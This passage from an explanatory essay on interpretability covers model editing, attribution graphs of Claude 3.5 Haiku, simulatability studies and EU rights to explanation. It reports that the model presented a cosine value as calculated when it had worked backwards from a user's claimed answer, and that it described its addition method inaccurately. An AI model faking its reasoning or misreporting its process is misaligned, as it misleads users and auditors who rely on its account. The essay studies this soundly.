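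The result for erasing is especially surprising, because one would expect to have to remove a fact from where it is stored. Tracing helped most clearly in a rather artificial task, where the edit had to make the model answer correctly even though noise hid the subject. Causal tracing also hides the subject with noise, but the gain was still only about 3 points.

#### What the result refutes

The result counts against using causal tracing to choose a layer for each edit. It also weakens the common argument that researchers must have found the weights responsible for a behaviour if editing those weights changes it. Hase and colleagues point out that such an experiment doesn't rule out that editing other weights would work just as well, and here it usually did.

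Their explanation is that one layer can override others. Suppose one layer adds 3 to the score of "Seattle" and an edit makes another layer add 5 to the score of "Paris". The answer changes to "Paris", but the weights that raise the score of "Seattle" are unchanged. A successful edit therefore doesn't prove that the old information is gone, which matters to developers who need to remove information from a model and not just correct an answer.

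The finding fits Meng and colleagues' conjecture that any middle layer could store a fact. Hase and colleagues offer a similar one: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." But the two groups cite conflicting evidence on whether layers are interchangeable. Meng and colleagues cite a study in which reordering the layers made little difference, while Hase and colleagues cite one in which it badly damaged the model. If order matters, it is puzzling that an edit can enter the stream at so many points, and Hase and colleagues leave this question open.

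#### What it leaves standing

Causal tracing can still correctly identify which activations carry a fact. Hase and colleagues think it does, and conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing also helped show that the last token of the subject is important, and ROME works better on average at that token than at others. ROME's default layer also came from averaged tracing results, so tracing may help pick one layer for all facts but be useless for choosing a separate layer for each fact.

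The study covers only short English statements of fact in two models with at most six billion weights. It compares whole layers and didn't test whether a finer division, such as subcomponents, gives better guidance. Gradient routing avoids the difficulty because the developer decides where the knowledge will go before the model learns it.

One can use ROME without causal tracing. *CounterMoral* (2026), for example, applies ROME to a model's moral judgements by editing the layer that a standard editing toolkit uses by default.

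### Separating memorised text by curvature

Other edits don't target a particular fact. *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) is about how weights that reproduce memorised text differ from weights that serve more general skills. Curvature is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move in a given direction. In a well-trained model, moving the weights along a high-curvature direction soon makes predictions much worse, while moving them along a flat direction has little effect.

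Averaging over many texts makes this useful. Suppose a small change in one direction raises the loss by 0.1 on each of 1,000 texts, because they all depend on the same general skill. A change in another direction raises the loss by 5 on one memorised text and doesn't affect the rest, so the average rise is only 0.005. By removing the directions that barely change the average loss, an editor can hope to remove the memorised text and keep the skill, without first listing the memorised texts.

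The paper compares continuations from the original model with those from three edited versions. On a piece of website boilerplate, the original continues "item has been saved to read later from any device". The version edited with K-FAC, a standard approximation of curvature, continues "item is currently saved to", which is different but still plausible website text. A version edited with a competing method only repeats the word "measure". In a list of numbers, the original continues 008, 018, 028, 038, while the K-FAC version continues 008, 019, 029, 039, mostly keeping the steps of ten but losing the exact sequence.

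These examples illustrate the aim, but they are too few to establish the separation. Establishing it requires comparing scores for factual recall, arithmetic and reasoning before and after the edit. Arithmetic is especially interesting because a model might solve a sum with a general procedure or with narrow, rarely used weights that look much like memorisation.

### Turning every emoticon into a surprised face

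Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD) allows more specific edits, because each subcomponent has a read direction and a write direction that can be changed separately. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make their small language model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with the letter "o" after the colon. The edit has to use a signal inside the model that distinguishes emoticon colons from other colons, because putting "o" after every colon would ruin ordinary text.

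The researchers found six subcomponents in the third layer's second feedforward matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon and little else. They chose 2.mlp.down:2359, which Bushnaq and colleagues list with the automatic label "punctuation marks starting an emoticon". They kept its read direction v and replaced its write direction u:

W′ = W − (u + α û) vᵀ

Here û is a direction of length 1 that raises the score of "o", and α sets the strength of the edit. Subtracting u vᵀ removes the old subcomponent, and subtracting α û vᵀ puts the new one in its place. The second minus sign is needed because the subcomponent's activation, v · x, is negative on emoticons. If the activation is −2 and α is 3, the new subcomponent contributes −3 × −2 = 6 times û, which makes "o" more likely.

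To measure the intended effect, the researchers took the average probability of "o" at the places where the subcomponent is active. They measured side effects as the divergence between the edited and original models' predictions, in two ways:

- The nearby measure covers the 20 tokens before and the 20 tokens after each place where the subcomponent is causally important.
- The global measure covers tokens from the whole dataset on which the subcomponent is not causally important.

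Editing the subcomponent can cause damage nearby even if it responds only to emoticons, because attention in the fourth layer can carry the changed signal to later tokens.

#### The comparison with trained adapters

For comparison, the researchers trained low-rank adapters (LoRAs), which add a small learned change to a weight matrix. The adapters changed the same matrix as the manual edit. Training rewarded them for predicting "o" in the right places and penalised changes to the predictions for the surrounding tokens.

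| Training examples | Nearby side effects | Global side effects |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | The adapter did better | The manual edit did better |
| 947 | The adapter did better | The adapter did better |

Each example has 41 tokens, so ten examples contain about 400 tokens and 947 contain about 39,000. The smaller set probably gave the adapter few chances to learn what it should not change. Even the larger set is small by language-model standards, so the manual edit has an advantage only when examples are very scarce.

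The manual edit itself needed no examples, but the decomposition behind it took far more training text than either adapter. The adapters also depended on the decomposition, since their examples were the places where 2.mlp.down:2359 is causally important. For emoticons, though, a developer without a decomposition could easily find examples with a text search. Bushnaq and colleagues see more promise for manual edits where labelled examples are hard to get, or where people need to understand what an edit does.

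#### What the edit tests

The experiment tests only the subcomponent's read direction. If "o" appears after the right colons, the read direction does pick out emoticons. Because the edit replaced the old write direction, the result provides little evidence about what the subcomponent contributed before.

Even the test of the read direction is weaker than it could be, because a place counts as a target whenever the subcomponent is active there. If it were also active on a colon in a timetable, an "o" there would count as a success rather than a side effect. Having people mark the emoticons would fix this. Another useful control would be to give the new write direction to an unrelated subcomponent, which should make "o" appear in that subcomponent's contexts instead.

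The objection from Hase and colleagues applies here too. The adapters produced the same behaviour through a different change to the same matrix, so the success of the manual edit doesn't show that this subcomponent is the only place to intervene.

Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents that deal only with them. Many behaviours don't have such dedicated subcomponents. Changing the write direction of the polysemantic subcomponent in the princess circuit, for example, would also affect text that has nothing to do with women.

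The researchers used the first interpretable edit they tried and expect better ones are possible. Choosing the new write direction with the fourth layer's weights in mind might disturb that layer less. They also suggest training an adapter that can use only the read or write directions of chosen subcomponents. Training would find the most effective change, and people could still see which signals that change responds to or what it writes.

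## From a labelled circuit to an explanation a person can use

An edit that has the predicted effect is good evidence that a part does what its label suggests. Even if a researcher checks every part of a circuit this way, the result is a diagram of named parts, joined by arrows with scores, for one token of one answer. Someone who asks why the model gave that answer would learn something from the diagram but would probably still have questions.

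### A graph that can't produce the answer

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish computational graphs from attribution graphs. A computational graph contains the operation at every step, so anyone can use it to calculate the output for a text. An attribution graph shows only how strongly the parts influenced each other on one text, so calculating the output requires going back to the model. Their diagrams for the princess and bracket prompts are attribution graphs.

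To see what is missing, take a part that receives two signals, a = 2 and b = 3, and has an activation of 5. Multiplying each signal by its gradient gives scores of 2 and 3. At least two rules fit these numbers:

| Rule | Activation at a = 2, b = 3 | Scores of a and b | Activation at a = 2, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a and b | 5 | 2 and 3 | 3 |
| Add a and b, but output 0 if the total is below 4 | 5 | 2 and 3 | 0 |

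Both rules give the same attribution graph, but they lead to different predictions when b falls to 1.

Bushnaq and colleagues call their explanations incomplete because they think a full explanation would be an algorithm essentially equivalent to the one the network runs. They plan to study how subcomponents interact at the nonlinear steps, such as the function that acts on the neurons. They speculate that these interactions are fairly simple, because it would be hard to make so many subcomponents removable if many of them interacted.

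### What a short account leaves out

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features to trace answers given by Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in October 2024. In the graph for the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which together with features for "capital" make "Austin" a more likely answer. A good short account is that the model works out the state and then recalls its capital.

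That explanation is incomplete, because the graph also has direct connections from Dallas to Austin, which skip the state. Another late feature makes "Austin" less likely specifically when it is the probable next word. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that such features regulate the model's confidence. Many other active features do something obvious. In prompts about addition, for example, some detect only that the text is about numbers, and others make any number more likely as the next token. The model needs these features to answer, but they don't explain how it produced one number rather than another.

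Lindsey and colleagues conclude that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe the model's mechanisms faithfully. The princess prompt posed the same problem on a smaller scale. Its six-part circuit was easy to follow but failed the test that the 150-part circuit was built to pass.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest a description with adjustable detail. Their current method sorts subcomponents largely into those that matter on a text and those that don't. A future version could predict the level of detail at which each subcomponent starts to matter, so a reader could start with a few and add more as needed. Leaving out nearly inactive subcomponents does little harm when the goal is only to understand a model's ordinary behaviour. It is riskier when editing the model, because an edit might create one of the rare combinations of ablations in which those subcomponents matter.

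### One token out of hundreds

A graph covers one token. The program that draws it treats all the earlier text as given, even though in a long answer the model wrote much of that text itself.

Lindsey and colleagues give an example in which the model had to find cos(23423) and multiply it by 5. The user claimed to have worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model wrote 0.8 for the cosine, as if it had calculated it, but the graph for this token shows that it had worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5. A graph for the final answer alone would presumably have shown 0.8 being multiplied by 5, which looks like a genuine calculation, so the researchers had to choose the right token to discover what the model had done.

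Even this graph does not show why the model used the claimed answer. The method holds the attention proportions fixed, so it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to it.

The features that cause a word are sometimes active well before the model writes it. When Claude 3.5 Haiku continued a poem whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there led the model to write a line ending in "habit". Changing the planned word at other tokens had no effect on the last word. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no features for the planned words.

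### Labels that fit only partly

A label uses a human concept, and the model may divide the world differently. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognise elephants more by their hide than by their shape, and others that identify fish partly by the fingers of the anglers holding them. A part of such a network that responds to the fingers rather than the fish could be active on nearly every photograph of a fish, and most photographs from a similar collection would then support the label "fish". Someone who relied on that label would wrongly expect the part to respond to a fish in open water, where there are no fingers.

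Here the examples fit the label because fish and fingers usually appear together, whereas in the labelling errors described earlier, the examples could have shown what the labeller missed. To separate fish from fingers, a researcher has to consider the fingers as a possible cause and look for pictures with only one of the two.

One of the features that Lindsey and colleagues grouped under "Texas" is active on text about law and government in Texas. The legal content is irrelevant to the question about the capital, but it might matter in a prompt about a court case. Even accurate labels for all the parts would not resolve Nanda's worry about what parts do in combination.

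### How often the graphs help, and how long they take

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The estimate is rough, and they were judging their own method. Their published examples come from the successful cases, and they believe that even in those they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

They report that an experienced reader can often spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually has the overall picture within one or two hours, although experiments to check it can take longer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says the work takes a few hours for prompts of only tens of words. If failed attempts take as long as successful ones, then at one or two hours per graph and a success rate of a quarter, each useful graph takes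 four to eight hours.

At one or two hours per token, tracing a 200-token reply would take 200 to 400 hours, or five to ten working weeks. Many tokens are routine and wouldn't need tracing, but the cosine example shows that it can be hard to know in advance which ones matter. Anthropic points out that modern models write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and that both the method and how people interpret its results would have to improve to handle that length. Automatic labelling can reduce the work, but it doesn't help with prompts whose graphs are uninformative.

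A low success rate matters especially when researchers look for something dangerous and don't find it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model contains a dangerous mechanism, and that a search would find such a mechanism a quarter of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7%:

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) ≈ 0.077

Lindsey and colleagues make the same point without figures. They write that finding no problems in a model using their current method would be only modest evidence that the model is safe.

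### Two accounts of 36 + 59

People would save a great deal of work if they could simply ask a model how it reached an answer. Lindsey and colleagues tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, which had correctly added 36 and 59 to get 95. When they asked how it had got this, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens.

The graph shows a different method, with two pathways that work in parallel. One estimates the size of the answer. Its features respond to a number near 36 and another near 60, and they activate a feature for a sum near 92. The other pathway finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9 activates a feature for a sum that ends in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

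The researchers also drew a graph for the conversation in which they asked for the explanation, and found that the same features produced the 95, so the model had not switched to carrying for that conversation. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating the explanations in its training text, and learned to calculate them by a separate process.

Since the features belong to a transcoder, the two pathways are a hypothesis about the original model. A test in an unrelated context supports part of it. The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to predict the year. The journal was founded in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 plus 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with one for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998 instead. This result is expected if the feature supplies the last digit,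 but nobody could have predicted it from the model's own explanation.

Both accounts lead to 95, so correct answers can't show which is right, but mistakes might. Adding 32 and 46 involves no carrying, so a person using the written method couldn't get it wrong by forgetting a carry. A model that misjudged the size of the sum could still answer 68 or 88 instead of 78, with the right last digit.

### What counts as an explanation

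Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to reach other practical goals such as more precise control. Prediction and control are different standards. The carrying account lets a user predict most of Haiku's sums, because the method gives the right answer and the model usually does too, but it wouldn't help a developer change how the model finds the last digit.

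Lindsey and colleagues judge their circuits mainly by whether interventions have the expected effect. In the prompt about Dallas, they suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This test is more specific than the one by Patel and colleagues, who only strengthened or weakened the group for Texas. When Lindsey and colleagues substituted places that were not US states, they sometimes had to activate the new features much more strongly, which suggests that these features fit less naturally into the circuit. The test supports the two-step account, but it doesn't rule out the direct connections from Dallas to Austin that the same graph shows.

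People who ask for an explanation often want to know why the model gave one answer and not another. The alternative they have in mind determines which parts are relevant. When someone asks Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Jordan plays, it answers "basketball", and the circuits that Lindsey and colleagues found explain different things about that answer:

| Question | Relevant part of the circuit |
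|---|---|
| Why basketball and not tennis? | Features for Michael Jordan favour "basketball" |
| Why a sport and not some other word? | Features for the word "sport" favour the names of sports |
| Why an answer and not an apology? | Features for familiar names suppress others that make the model say it can't answer |

The last row is surprising because it shows that the model declines to answer by default. When the researchers asked about an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin, nothing suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model output an apology. Someone who asked only why the model answered basketball rather than tennis would have no reason to mention this mechanism.

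Sharkey and colleagues describe a similar difference within interpretability. Much of the older research on attribution was about why a model made one particular decision, while mechanistic interpretability is about how a model solves a whole class of problems. A correct explanation of how a model solves a class of problems can still leave a person not knowing why their own case came out as it did.

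Many researchers also want explanations to be short, and Bushnaq and colleagues ask what should be short. VPD favours a short list of weights for each text, but the computation those weights perform, which is what people want to understand, may still be complicated. The two rules in the earlier example use the same two signals, but the one with a threshold takes longer to state. The researchers say they have no general way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is. Even a short, true explanation can be too general to help. For example, "The model chose a likely next word" is true of most answers but doesn't explain why the model chose that word.

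### Whether explanations improve predictions

Of these standards, prediction is perhaps the easiest to measure. Researchers use the term simulatability for the degree to which explanations help someone predict a model's outputs:

simulatability = accuracy with explanations − accuracy without explanations

If people correctly predict 60% of a model's answers without explanations and 70% with them, the simulatability is 0.10. Studies with people are expensive, so researchers often use a second model to make the predictions, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) does.

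Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people and language models a yes/no question and a model's answer, then asked them to predict that model's answer to a changed version of the question. For example, "Could a cheetah outrun a car?" became a question about a sports car. Hong and Roth compared predictions made with and without the model's own written explanation of its first answer.

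The explanations helped both people and the language models that acted as judges. On average, they raised a weaker judge's accuracy by about 0.31 and a stronger judge's by about 0.15. The stronger judge had less room to improve because it already predicted the answers fairly well without help. It made little difference whether the model had reasoned step by step before answering or justified its answer afterwards.

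Explanations may have raised accuracy partly by making the judges more willing to guess, in addition to making their guesses better. On one set of changed questions, the weaker judge's accuracy without explanations was only 0.405, worse than tossing a coin. The judges had to decide whether they could infer an answer at all, so they presumably declined to guess in many cases.

Hong and Roth also note that a model's explanation of itself may not match the process that produced its answer. Their results suggest that such an explanation can still help people predict the model's behavior, so better predictions don't prove that an explanation describes the mechanism.

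More detail doesn't always make an explanation more useful. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 mini used explanations to predict how another model would answer changed questions about a text. Among explanations based on attribution scores, those that gave the most influential sentence helped most, and those that listed single tokens helped less. Having a language model rewrite the explanations more fluently did not reliably improve the predictions. The study concerns parts of the input, not weights, but it gives little reason to expect a longer, finer list to help a reader more.

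#### Judges that ignore the explanation

*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to be careful with results from language-model judges. The judges had to predict how a classifier would label texts, for example, which occupation it would assign to the person in a biography. The classifier was right on half of the test texts, so a judge that ignored it and always chose the correct label would score 0.5.

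Without explanations or examples of the classifier's behaviour, the judges scored above 0.7 on several datasets. To score 0.7, a judge must match at least 40% of the classifier's errors, since 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Presumably the same texts were difficult for both the judges and the classifier. Adding explanations changed the judges' predictions only slightly, whether the explanations were influential words, general concepts or written reasons.

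The content of the explanations also seemed to matter little. To distinguish dentists from physicians and surgeons, one method described dentists with terms such as "teeth" and "dentistry". Another gave terms such as "professor" and "scholarship", marked as counting against the label. Both methods averaged 0.712 on this task.

Researchers can hide the names of the labels, so that a judge has to learn from the explanations what "Class 1" means. But when Poché and colleagues did this, the highest-scoring "explanation" only revealed the hidden names and contained no information about how the classifier works. They recommend including an explanation like this in every such test for comparison, and testing more of the cases where the model makes mistakes.

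Explanations helped most with emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where the judges did worse without help. One of the four judge models also showed a different pattern from the rest, so the paper doesn't conclude that the judges never used the explanations.

None of these studies tested explanations based on weights. The closest example is probably the bracket-counting circuit in OpenAI's sparse model, which the researchers used to predict the model's mistakes on long lists. But they were experts who had found the circuit themselves, and the model was small and trained to be easy to read. A fair test for other users would compare people who have the circuit diagram with people who have seen only examples of the model's behaviour.

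### What a person can demand by law

In the European Union, people can have a legal right to an explanation. The EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 on case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, in which a mobile phone company had refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation entitles people in this position to meaningful information about the logic involved.

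The Court ruled that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. It may be enough to tell the person how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

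Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The organisation that used the system must give the explanation. The right covers decisions based on a system's output in most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, if they have legal or similarly serious effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the rule in the credit case, Article 86 can also apply when a human makes the final decision.

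The date when people can start relying on Article 86 is less clear than it was. The Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law has moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for the others. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so it appears to keep the original date. But it applies only to high-risk systems, so lawyers could argue that it has little effect until the rules for those systems apply.

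A list of weights would satisfy neither law. Even with scores added, it would be harder to understand than the formula the Court considered insufficient. A labelled circuit would be easier to read, but a graph of several hundred parts is not concise, and a person refused credit would still have to work out what it meant for their case.

A company can test whether a higher income would have changed the result by changing the income and running the system again, without knowing anything about the weights. Circuits could be more useful for checking an explanation that someone has already written. The Court requires an explanation of the procedure *actually* applied, and a language model might describe its credit decisions as fluently and as wrongly as Claude 3.5 Haiku described its addition. A circuit could give an auditor evidence of whether the description matches the procedure, although it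 could not supply the reasons of an employee who made the final decision.
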